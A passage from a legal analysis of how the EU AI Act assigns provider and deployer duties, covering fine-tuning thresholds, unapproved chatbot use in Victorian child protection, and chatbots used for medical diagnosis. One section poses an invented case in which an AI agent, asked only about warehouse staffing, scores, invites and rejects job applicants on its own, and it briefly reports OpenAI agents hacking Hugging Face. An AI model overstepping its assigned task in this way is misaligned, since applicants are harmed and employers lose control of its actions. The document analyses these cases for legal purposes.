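The company is below the threshold by a factor of about 28,000. To reach it, the company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, a third as much text as the original maker used.

Model makers do not always publish these figures. If the company does not know the original amount and cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. In the example, this fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is about 60 times lower than the real threshold but still about 440 times more than the company used.

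The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that those who modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It may also be unclear who modified the model. Some sellers fine-tune a model for customers through an API and keep the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, so the seller may then be the one who modified the model.

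A company that did cross the threshold with an ordinary model would have fairly modest duties, covering only the modification. It would document its changes and new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one would too, and the company would have further duties. By contrast, a company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool takes on a provider's duties for the entire system.

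A threshold based on computation measures how much training the company did, so a short round of fine-tuning could fall below it and still teach a model to reject everyone with a gap in their employment history. This weakness is less serious because the hiring tool is high-risk however little computation the company used, so applicants don't depend on the model rules alone.

### The exclusion for internal use

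According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties for models should not apply "when an own model is used for purely internal processes". This exception holds only if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. It does not cover models with systemic risk.

A hiring tool fails the second condition because it helps decide who gets a job. The European Commission explicitly treats internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU as placing a model on the market. A company that had crossed the one-third threshold would therefore have the duties of a model provider even if it used its fine-tuned model only internally. The exclusion would more likely help a company that modified a model to sort its own engineering notes.

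The larger risk is that a company will read the recital as exempting internal tools in general. The recital covers only models, and an internal ranking tool can be a high-risk system just as one for sale can.

Even for models, people can disagree about whether the conditions are met. Schnurr gives the example of a model in a back-office function that gradually comes to support a service for customers, although the company never supplies the model to anyone. The exclusion stops applying once the process becomes essential to that service, but it would be difficult to say when that happens.

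### Avoiding provider status through technical choices

Compliance costs give companies a reason to look for a design that keeps them out of the provider's role. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They list ways to reduce the burden that comply with the letter of the Act but defeat its aims, which they call "avoision" because they fall between avoidance and evasion. Most of their examples are predictions, since there was little evidence of actual behaviour when they wrote.

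A deployer might try to avoid becoming a provider by steering a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it. The effect may be the same, but the deployer could argue that a prompt is too slight a change to count as a substantial modification. This strategy does not work for a general chatbot or any other system that was not already high-risk, because the change-of-purpose rule does not require a technical change. A company that adopts a prompt template for ranking applicants can therefore become the provider even if it leaves the model unchanged.

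The strategy is more likely to work if the company starts with a hiring system that is already high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) does not apply to such systems, so an authority would have to show a substantial modification. The authority might still succeed, because the definition of substantial modification refers to effects on compliance, not to any particular technique. Schnurr also includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile.

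Sellers can also define their product's intended uses narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond them becomes the provider. As Yew and colleagues point out, this strategy works because the change-of-purpose rule moves the provider's duties from the seller to the customer. The Commission's draft guidelines limit the strategy by disregarding any exclusion of a use that the seller's own marketing contradicts.

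Sellers can also present a product for a high-risk field as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful there. Yew and colleagues use education as their example. The change-of-purpose rule could make a school or university responsible for what it does with the product, but the seller would then avoid that responsibility, as it intended. The better answer is that a finished product with a user interface is a system, whatever its seller calls it, and that under the draft guidelines a seller that promotes it for grading has given it a high-risk purpose.

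Some companies might train smaller models, or spread training over many machines, to stay below a computation threshold or make the total hard to measure. This may keep a model out of the systemic-risk class, but it does not help anyone who builds a hiring tool, because neither Annex III nor the change-of-purpose rule depends on a model's size.

In the last group of strategies, a company claims that its tool is not an AI system. It might have the model give only advice that a person can ignore, or pass the model's results through conventional software with fixed rules. The change-of-purpose rule cannot defeat this claim, since it applies only to AI systems. But Yew and colleagues probably overrate the argument about advice, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. Adding conventional software also does little to support the claim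 if an AI model still scores the CVs, because the Commission would assess the connected parts together.

### An agent that selects applicants without being told to

People build tools, publish prompts and brand assistants deliberately, but an AI agent, a system that plans a task and carries it out with other software, can take on work that nobody chose to give it. Suppose an employer connects an agent to its email, calendars and personnel database. A manager who wants a staffing plan asks the agent to make sure that a new warehouse has enough staff by March. The agent instead finds 200 unanswered applications, scores them, invites twelve people to interview and sends the rest a rejection.

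This example is invented, but Schnurr describes the general case, in which a seller adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system and a customer connects it to systems across the organisation. In other fields, agents have already gone far beyond their assignments. OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, warned that similar incidents were likely, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

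As with a chatbot, the employer is a deployer, not a provider, if the seller advertises the agent for every task and excludes no high-risk uses. This may be common, since the main attraction of such an agent is the range of tasks it can do.

Article 25(1)(c) fits badly when the agent's seller has clearly excluded hiring. It applies to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that modifies a system's purpose, and the agent is none of these. The manager's request did not mention applicants, and no instruction, policy or sales document gave the agent a new purpose. The task may be over by the time anyone notices. A conformity assessment has to come before first use, but nobody can arrange one for a use they don't know is coming.

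The broad reading could still make the employer a provider, since the agent acted under the employer's authority and its actions were arguably the employer's use of it. But the employer would then have a provider's duties because of a choice no person made.

The Commission's draft guidelines extend its rule on connected systems to agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", according to a passage quoted by the compliance company Enzai. The word "intended" excludes the warehouse case, where nobody intended any selection.

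Schnurr writes that responsibility could fall on the provider of the agent or on the operator in whose environment it acts. He does not choose between them, and asks the AI Office for guidance on how to divide responsibility and whether Article 25(1)(c) can cover purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

There is a good case for holding the employer responsible. It decided which systems the agent could reach, and it could have withheld the personnel database or required a person to approve every message to an applicant. It also benefits from the work. But the employer cannot test how the agent will interpret every vague request, and giving the agent access to a database is not the same as instructing it to select people from it.

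The seller can better prevent the problem across all its customers. It designed how the agent plans, can test it on ordinary office requests, and could make it stop and ask before it evaluates anyone. But a seller that has honestly excluded hiring would lose much of the exclusion's benefit if it became the provider whenever its agent ignored the exclusion. The seller also cannot see what data each customer has connected.

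It would therefore be fairer to divide the duties. The seller could be responsible for how readily the agent takes on high-risk work, and the employer for the access and supervision it gives the agent. Article 25(1) does not allow that split for either agents or chatbots.

Official work on agents has barely begun. According to Uuk, members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, discussed agents in November 2026 as one of two possible subjects for future advice. Until there is guidance, an employer should probably not count as a provider the first time its agent selects applicants without being asked to. Its position changes if somebody reads the agent's logs and the employer still lets the agent carry on, because the employer has then made the deliberate choice that was missing the first time.

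## A child protection worker uses ChatGPT without approval

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court needed the report to decide how to protect a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. The worker's employer, the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, had not approved ChatGPT for this work but had no specific rule against it.

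The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, investigated the case. Its report, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), describes in unusual detail what the worker did with ChatGPT and what the employer could have known about it. According to *GenAI in the workplace*, an article by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, OVIC was the first Australian privacy commissioner to make findings on an employee's use of generative AI at work.

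### The errors in the court report

The court report mentioned that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. In its worst error, the report later treated the same doll as a strength of the parents, because they had given their child "age-appropriate toys". OVIC concluded that nobody could reasonably expect a human practitioner to have written this. The report also played down the parents' behaviour as "alleged misconduct", and some of its sentences made no sense.

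The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department then withdrew and replaced the report. The errors did not change any decision about the child, though they understated the danger.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional but denied entering personal information. OVIC found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details. Colleagues indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use the tool. Nobody could check what the worker had typed, because the department's logs recorded only visits to the ChatGPT website.

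The worker's team had known about the practice for at least three or four months. When the department reviewed the 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year, it found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. That figure is uncertain because the signs included American spelling and overly positive language, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a text came from a chatbot or was just poor work.

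Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13% of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. Many may have done nothing risky. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, but only ten replied, with answers such as translation and study.

### What OVIC held the department responsible for

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of Victoria's privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Because the department was at fault for its own lack of safeguards, OVIC did not need to decide whether the worker's act was legally the department's.

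In its defence, the department cited its technology policy, code of conduct and online privacy training. The worker had breached several provisions of the technology policy. OVIC replied that staff could not learn from general rules how to handle a new kind of tool. The department had held briefings that covered the risks of generative AI, but only for managers.

In October 2023 the department told all staff not to enter client information into public AI tools. OVIC thought the guidance broadly sound but insufficient for child protection, because the department could not see whether anyone followed it. In September 2024 it ordered the department to:

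- forbid child protection staff to use such tools in their official duties
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and look regularly for new ones to block
- prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
- report four times on how well these measures worked

The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the case an isolated incident. In OVIC's foreword, however, Information Commissioner Sean Morrison warned that public employees were already experimenting with such tools. That October, a member of the state parliament questioned the Minister for Children about the order (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024).

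The department had to keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026. Neither the department nor OVIC appears to have announced whether the blocks continue. OVIC has extended its advice beyond ChatGPT to all publicly available generative AI tools. The June 2026 version of OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) states that public bodies should not use such tools for decisions or assessments that may have consequences for individuals.

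One of OVIC's examples closely resembles the recruiter's case. A hiring manager pastes five candidates' CVs, interview notes and references into a public chatbot and asks for six paragraphs recommending one candidate. OVIC treats this as a breach of privacy law, whatever purpose the chatbot's seller intended it for.

### Whether Annex III covers the court report

Suppose a child protection worker in the EU did the same thing after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. Morrison found it difficult to imagine a higher-risk use of AI than child protection. Yet Annex III does not mention child protection, and the European Commission treats its list of uses as exhaustive. Three entries come close:

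- **Justice.** Point 8(a), which Springlex (2024) reproduces, covers systems for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" in researching facts and applying the law. The department was asking the court for an order, not doing the court's work for it. An expert whom the court itself had appointed would be a closer fit.
- **Law enforcement.** One entry covers assessing the risk that someone will become the victim of a crime, which is much of what the worker was doing. But it applies only to systems for law enforcement authorities or those acting for or supporting them, and a child protection department is not normally one.
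- **Public services.** Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. Whether a child can safely live at home is a different question from whether a family qualifies for support.

The use therefore probably falls outside Annex III, so nobody would have high-risk duties for it. This is uncomfortable because the Act would regulate software that sorts applications for a shop job more strictly than a chatbot that helps a worker describe the danger to a child. The Commission could add child protection to Annex III.

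With slightly different facts, the use would fall within Annex III. Suppose an EU welfare office has banned chatbots, but a caseworker there pastes a family's file into ChatGPT and asks whether the family qualifies for an essential benefit. If OpenAI has not effectively excluded such uses, ChatGPT is already high-risk under the Commission's draft. Whether the office or the caseworker is the deployer then matters, because the deployer has the duties in Article 26.

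### Using a system "under its authority"

The Act does not define the "authority" under which a deployer uses an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Employees who act "within the procedures and under the control" of their organisation are not deployers themselves.

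Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), an organisation can be a deployer without technical control over a system, as long as it decides what the system is used for and how. Employees who act under its instructions and control are not separate deployers.

Both sets of guidelines are non-binding and concern other parts of the Act, though the Act defines a deployer the same way throughout. Neither discusses an employee who breaks the rules. The caseworker is under the office's control in the sense that it can discipline or dismiss them, but they are hardly acting within its procedures, and the office has not decided to use ChatGPT for anything.

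**The office is the deployer.** TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* says, without much argument, that an organisation whose employees use AI has a deployer's obligations whether or not it approved the tools. There is a good case for this view, since the caseworker used ChatGPT to do the office's work and the family will receive the office's decision. The European Commission also wants responsibilities under the Act's prohibitions to reflect who is best placed to take preventive measures. An employer can train staff, block websites and supply a better tool, while the family cannot do any of this.

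But this answer makes "under its authority" mean little more than "by its employees". An office would still be the deployer of a chatbot that a caseworker opened on a private phone, even if it had forbidden chatbots, blocked them on its computers and trained its staff.

**The caseworker is the deployer.** The definition of a deployer includes individuals, and assessing a benefit claim is not personal use. If the Commission's exclusion does not cover an employee who ignored their instructions, that employee could be a deployer in their own right.

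Treating the caseworker as the deployer would have strange consequences. The caseworker would personally have to keep ChatGPT's logs and appoint a competent person to oversee it, and could be fined for not doing so. Few families would be better protected. Treating the employee as the deployer is more convincing when they pursue their own ends, such as a recruiter who ranks the company's applicants for a private recruitment business.

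**It depends on what the office knew or tolerated.** On this view, an employer that knows its staff use a banned chatbot and lets them continue has accepted responsibility for that use. This fits the Commission's explanation of authority better than automatic attribution does, because an employer that tolerates a practice has, in a sense, decided to allow it.

The Victorian case shows how hard it is to establish what an organisation knew. Colleagues knew what the worker was doing, but the investigation did not establish that senior managers did. The team manager signed the report but could have done so without knowing how the worker had written it. The department's logs contained nearly 900 names, but it checked them only after the incident. A test that required actual knowledge would have protected the department until it checked.

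It would be better to ask what the employer should have known. By that standard, the department's position looks weak from the time its logs had recorded hundreds of visits, even if nobody had read the logs.

### How common unapproved use is

Surveys suggest that few large employers could now claim to be surprised by unapproved AI use. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

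The market research firm IDC reported in 2025 that 56% of employees used unauthorised AI tools at work, while 23% used tools that their organisation had approved and governed. These figures come second-hand from Locai, which sells AI services and so benefits if employers worry about unapproved tools.

IDC's figure cannot apply to European workers in general, because only about a quarter of them use AI for work, according to 2026 Commission data cited by the think tank interface. Reported AI use will be much higher in surveys of office staff than in surveys that include cleaners and bus drivers.

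The surveys also count very different acts as unapproved use. An employee who asks a forbidden chatbot to shorten an email breaks the same rule as one who asks it to assess a benefit claim, but only the second task resembles the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The figures give employers reason to expect unapproved use, but they don't measure how much of it is high-risk.

### Data protection law as a precedent

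EU data protection law has dealt with disobedient employees for longer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on controllers and processors that the controller is usually the organisation, not an individual within it.

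The EDPB makes an exception for employees who exceed their authority by using data for their own purposes. Such an employee becomes a controller and takes on the resulting liability, though the organisation must still have suitable safeguards, including training, to prevent such use. The Victorian worker would not fall under this exception, because preparing court reports was the department's business. The caseworker who broke the ban to process the office's claims faster would not fall under it either.

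The Court of Justice has been equally unwilling to let organisations blame their staff. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a Berlin authority fined a property company over €14 million for the way it stored tenants' data. German courts had to decide whether the authority could do so without first attributing the infringement to an identified person.

The Court held in December 2023 that it could. A company is responsible for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did not know about them. However, an authority may fine the company only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

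In *juris* (C-741/21), decided in April 2024, a lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after objecting to it. The company argued that one of its employees had not followed instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability for damage simply by blaming a mistake on someone acting under its authority, because it must ensure that its staff follow its instructions correctly.

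In *juris*, the employee remained a person acting under the company's authority even while disobeying the company. If the same is true under the AI Act, the caseworker's use of ChatGPT remains under the office's authority despite the ban.

### Where the comparison fails

In the GDPR, "authority" describes an employer's relationship with the people who handle data, whereas in the AI Act, the European Commission applies the word to the AI system. An office may have authority over its caseworker but not over a ChatGPT account that the caseworker opened privately.

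In the data protection cases, the companies' role was also settled from the start. Deutsche Wohnen held its tenants' data and juris held the lawyer's, so each was plainly a controller before anything went wrong. The Court had to decide whether they were liable for what followed. In the caseworker's case, the dispute is whether the office is a deployer at all.

The laws also have different aims. The Closing Window, a newsletter, describes the GDPR as a human rights law that binds any organisation processing personal data, and the AI Act as a product safety law about AI systems. An organisation can usually meet its GDPR duties by taking measures suited to the risk, and can improve them after an incident. Under the AI Act, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment before first use, which an office cannot do for a use it has banned.

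The precedent is therefore a persuasive argument for imposing a deployer's duties but a weak one for imposing a provider's. A welfare office can reasonably be expected to supervise how its staff handle claims, and Article 26 requires little more than that. Making the office responsible for the design and testing of ChatGPT is a much larger step.

If a worker at an EU authority entered a child's file into ChatGPT to draft a court report, the GDPR would apply directly to the authority, whether or not Annex III covered the task. The authority would have to answer for the data's accuracy and security, much as the Victorian department did.

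### Whether an unauthorised employee can change the system's purpose

If the seller has effectively excluded benefit decisions, ChatGPT is not high-risk when the caseworker opens it. The office can then acquire high-risk duties only by changing the system's intended purpose and becoming a provider. Lawyers disagree about whether use alone can change the intended purpose, and the ban complicates the question further.

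It is easier to attribute an employee's use of a tool to the office than to attribute a decision about what the tool is for. Any caseworker can process a claim for the office, but an ordinary caseworker has no power to decide which systems the office uses or for what purposes. If changing a system's purpose requires a decision by the organisation, a caseworker who breaks a ban cannot make that decision on its behalf, because the office has already decided against the use.

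If merely using ChatGPT for a high-risk task makes the user a provider, and the law attributes all work-related use to the employer, one disobedient employee could make the office a provider. Each premise has some support, but the combined result seems wrong, because no office policy could prevent it and the office would be classified the same way as a company that had deliberately built a tool for assessing claims.

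The result could be different if the head of the benefits team told caseworkers to clear a backlog with ChatGPT despite the ban. Someone with power over how the team works would then have given the system a new purpose, and a court might well treat that as the office's decision. The Victorian worker's demonstrations to colleagues fall short of this because they were tips from a peer rather than instructions.

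### How far a ban protects an employer

A ban helps show that an employer has not adopted a chatbot for high-risk work, but it is much weaker evidence if the employer doesn't enforce it. For example, a welfare office that finds benefit assessments in its chatbot logs and only emails everyone a copy of the policy would struggle to argue a year later that it had never accepted the practice.

A ban offers even less protection against the Act's prohibitions. Article 5 forbids certain uses directly, and the European Commission reads "use" there to include any misuse, foreseeable or not. An employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions breaks the law even if the seller's terms forbid it. The Commission does not say whether the employer's own ban would help when an employee acts alone. Its broad reading of "use" does not apply to high-risk classification, because that depends on a system's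 intended purpose.

A well-enforced ban could also affect fines. When authorities set a fine under Article 99 of the AI Act, they must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. The GDPR has similar criteria, and the Court relied partly on them in *Deutsche Wohnen* when it required fault for fines. It might require fault under the AI Act too, which would help an employer that had done everything reasonable to stop the caseworker.

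OVIC's order gives some idea of what "everything reasonable" could involve where mistakes are especially dangerous. It required a clear instruction, blocks on particular websites, regular searches for new tools and reports on whether the measures worked. Few employers would need all of this for ordinary office work. Blocking websites on office computers also does not stop staff from opening them on a phone.

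Employers should also consider why staff break the rules. The Victorian worker wanted to finish reports faster and turn notes into full paragraphs. An approved tool for harmless writing tasks might meet some of that demand and would let the employer see more of what staff do. The employer would then clearly be the tool's deployer, but that seems worth accepting for the added oversight, especially as a deployer's duties are light outside high-risk uses.

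### AI literacy

One of those duties already applies. Article 4 requires deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who use AI systems on their behalf. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that this duty covers deployers of general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whatever the deployer's size or sector.

According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, the Commission said in 2025 that companies whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertising text or translate must comply with Article 4 and tell those employees about specific risks such as hallucination, where a chatbot presents false statements as fact. The Commission added that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and that high-risk systems might call for additional measures.

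That advice predates the Digital Omnibus, whose softer wording makes it harder to prove a breach by pointing to one employee's ignorance. But employers must still consider what their staff know, the context in which staff use AI and the people it affects. A welfare office must therefore consider the families who claim benefits, not only its caseworkers' productivity. The amended article also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

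Employers do not need to buy a standard course or obtain certificates, but the Bundesnetzagentur advises them to record what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. So an employee's mistake with a chatbot could cause legal trouble for the employer even when the Act imposes no high-risk duties.

Article 4 binds only providers and deployers, so it has the same weakness as Article 26 when employees use AI without approval. An employer that bans all AI might argue that it deploys none and has nobody to train, although its staff may be using chatbots without guidance. If the law attributes their use to the employer, the duty applies. Most employers of any size probably use some AI system officially and cannot make this argument.

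It is also unclear how much training helps. Interface finds no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires, and notes that employers' courses tend to focus on productivity rather than risk. About 550 employees of the Victorian department attended a talk on AI in October 2023, but most of it was about phishing, and only one bullet point covered the risks and limitations of generative AI. A more useful session for child protection workers would have shown how a chatbot can turn evidence of danger into praise for the parents.

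## A doctor asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis

A hospital patient has a fever, joint pain and a rash, and her doctor cannot explain the combination. He types her symptoms, age and blood results into the general chatbot that the hospital licenses for office work and asks for the five most likely diagnoses. He then orders a test for the second one on the list. The chatbot's seller has effectively excluded the uses in Annex III and does not market the chatbot for medicine.

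Annex III does not list diagnosis. It does list emergency patient triage, so the analysis would differ for a doctor who asked which emergency patients to treat first. A chatbot used for ordinary diagnosis can become high-risk only through product safety law, and for that it must first be a medical device. Medical device law has defined products by the manufacturer's intended purpose for decades, and it has its own rule for people who change that purpose.

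### When software is a medical device

The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The evidence for that purpose is the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation. The AI Act defines intended purpose very similarly, but refers to the provider instead of the manufacturer.

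The law firm Fieldfisher's *Update on e-health* quotes an MDR recital that almost describes the doctor's case: software for general purposes is not a medical device "even when used in a healthcare setting".

The Court of Justice took the same approach under the directive that preceded the MDR. *Brain Products* (C-219/11) concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its maker, BioSemi, sold it to researchers and stated that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor argued that ActiveTwo still needed certification as a medical device because doctors could use it for diagnosis. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that the Court ruled against requiring this certification for a product that its manufacturer did not conceive for medical purposes.

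A chatbot is therefore not a medical device just because it can diagnose a rash. Covington noted, however, that the Court had left it unclear what happens when a manufacturer sells a product to a hospital for a medical purpose but the label says otherwise. The MDR has since narrowed that gap by adding sales materials and statements to the directive's definition of intended purpose. If a salesperson showed the hospital how to diagnose patients with the chatbot, that would now be evidence of a medical purpose.

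According to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had considered a product that by its nature serves only medical purposes to be a medical device, whatever its maker calls it. A chatbot that also drafts emails would not meet that test.

*Snitem* (C-329/16) concerned software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering prescribing, and warns of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this function made the software a medical device, whereas software that only stores or transmits patient data is not one. It also held that use in a medical context is not sufficient, because the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be "specifically medical".

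If the doctor pasted in his patient's medication list and asked about interactions, the chatbot would do roughly what the software in *Snitem* did. It still would not be a medical device, because its seller has not given it a medical purpose.

The Court also accepted that a manufacturer can divide software into modules and certify only the medical ones. A seller could therefore add a diagnosis module to a chatbot without turning the whole product into a medical device. But in an ordinary chatbot the same text box handles every request, so there may be no separate module to certify.

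### The 2026 wristband ruling

In July 2026 the Court ruled on the subject again in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), this time under the MDR. A German company had sold blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. In its advertising, the manufacturer cited statistics on medical errors and explained that wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. The Court held that the wristbands were not devices.

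Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) derives two conditions from the ruling. The manufacturer's own information must indicate a medical use, and the product must objectively be able to perform a medical function. General statements about patient safety do not meet the first condition if they only help to sell the product without describing what it does.

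A capable chatbot probably meets the second condition. *Is my product a medical device?*, by the law firm Sidley, applies the ruling to AI tools and concludes that software is more likely to be a device if it ranks possible diagnoses, calculates risks or recommends treatment. Software that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter may be purely administrative. The doctor asked for a ranking of possible diagnoses, so his chatbot fails only the first condition.

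Sidley also points out that the possibility of printing medical details on the wristbands later did not affect their classification when the company supplied them. A chatbot is in a similar position before anyone types a prompt. But the comparison is weak, because the Court thought even printed wristbands would only identify patients, while a prompt can make a chatbot do something quite different from office work.

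The draft classification guidelines presume that a seller intends any high-risk use it has not excluded. Under these rulings, that presumption does not make a chatbot high-risk as a medical device, because a device needs a specifically medical purpose. The European Commission also accepts in the same draft that Article 6(1) of the AI Act does not extend product law to new products.

If the seller had not excluded any uses, the chatbot would still be high-risk because it could be used for tasks such as hiring. The hospital would then have a deployer's duties when its doctor asked about a rash, because of these non-medical uses.

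### Article 16 of the MDR and Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 16(1) of the MDR, like Article 25(1) of the AI Act, can transfer the maker's duties to someone else, but the two provisions differ in ways that matter to the hospital.

| | Article 16(1) MDR | Article 25(1) AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take on the duties | A distributor, importer or "other natural or legal person" | A "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" |
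| Use of one's own name | Supplying a device under that name, with an exception for some agreements with the manufacturer | Putting that name on a high-risk system |
| Change of purpose | Changing the intended purpose of a product that is already a device | Modifying the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk |
| Other changes | Modifying a device so that its compliance may be affected | Substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk |
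| Individual cases | Exempts anyone who adapts a device for one patient without changing its purpose | No exemption |
| The original maker | Not mentioned | Usually ceases to be the provider of that system and has to help the new one |

The MDR's change-of-purpose rule applies only to products that are already medical devices. The chatbot is not one, so the doctor cannot trigger the rule, however often he asks for diagnoses. The AI Act's 2021 proposal had a similar limit, but lawmakers removed it.

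Someone who turns an ordinary product into a medical one can still be its manufacturer under the general definition, which covers anyone who makes a device, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name. A company that repackaged the chatbot as a diagnostic assistant and sold it to clinics would probably qualify, but the doctor has not made or marketed a device.

### Off-label use of a certified device

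Article 16 is easier to test with a product that is already a device. Suppose the hospital has an AI tool certified for finding fractures in adults' X-rays, and a doctor uses it on a child. This is off-label use, meaning use outside the manufacturer's stated purpose. If that use "changes the intended purpose", the doctor or the hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties, including a clinical evaluation and a quality management system.

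The wording allows that result for both a doctor, who is a natural person, and a hospital, which is a legal person. Point (a) of Article 16(1) applies only to someone who makes the device available on the market. Point (b), on changes of purpose, has no such condition, so lawmakers may have meant it to cover people who supply nothing. The exemption for individual patients supports this reading. It covers a person who adapts a device for one patient "without changing its intended purpose", which suggests that it does not cover someone who changes the purpose, even for one patient.

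But that exemption concerns people who assemble or alter a device, and the doctor has only used an unaltered one on a different patient. The MDR also defines a "user" as a healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, but Article 16 does not mention users. When the MDR regulates use without a sale, it does so explicitly. Article 6(2) requires a device to comply with the MDR if a business uses it to provide diagnosis or treatment online to people in the EU, even if nobody has placed the device on the market. The same article also preserves national law on the medical profession.

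The best argument against treating the doctor as a manufacturer comes from the rules on monitoring devices after sale. Annex XIV requires manufacturers to look for systematic misuse and off-label use, so they can check whether the device's stated purpose is still correct. This requirement would make little sense if each off-label use had already created a new manufacturer with its own purpose.

Official guidance fits this view. DMP's *Cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply to importers*, from the Norwegian medicines agency, presents Article 16 as a rule on repackaging and other changes to devices. Fimea's *Repackaging and making of translations*, a page from the Finnish agency for the trade, lists the three triggers. Neither page discusses doctors, but that omission is only weak evidence for this view.

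Germany's reform of product liability law includes a condition that Article 16(1)(b) lacks. A person who substantially changes a product without the manufacturer's consent becomes the manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a talk published by the German medical technology association BVMed, quotes this provision. The speaker would use Article 16, including its rule on changes of purpose, to decide what counts as a substantial change to a medical device.

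On that approach, a doctor who uses the tool to examine one child's X-ray is not a manufacturer. A hospital that rolled the tool out to its children's wards would be closer to being one, because putting a device into service means making it available to its final users for its intended purpose.

Off-label use therefore probably falls somewhere between following the manufacturer's purpose and changing it. This gives some support to the view that a recruiter's prompt does not modify a chatbot's purpose under the AI Act, but it does not settle the dispute, because Article 25 expressly includes deployers. The fracture tool also has a documented purpose that someone has assessed, so we can tell how far the doctor has departed from it. But CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack such a reference point.

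### Devices that a hospital makes for itself

Suppose the hospital has its IT department build a diagnostic assistant on a general model. Because the hospital intends the software for diagnosis, it has probably made a medical device. Under Article 5(4) of the MDR, a device made and used within a health institution counts as put into service.

Article 5(5) exempts such devices from most of the MDR, but not from the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I. To qualify, the hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale, and it must have a suitable quality management system. It must also document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it and review experience from its clinical use.

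It must also show why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. Saving licence fees would not be a sufficient reason. This condition may be the hardest for a general diagnostic assistant to meet if certified products already do the same job.

The exemption would not cover the doctor's original question, because he has not manufactured anything. It is less clear whether a hospital manufactures a device when it gives a licensed chatbot standing instructions to diagnose patients and changes nothing else. If it does, the hospital needs far more paperwork than a doctor who types the same instructions every day.

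Even so, the MDR handles in-house tools more sensibly than the AI Act, which regulates an employer's own tools much like tools for sale. Under the MDR, a hospital that makes its own device has lighter duties than a commercial manufacturer, but it must still show that the device is safe and explain why it needed to make one.

### From medical device to high-risk AI system

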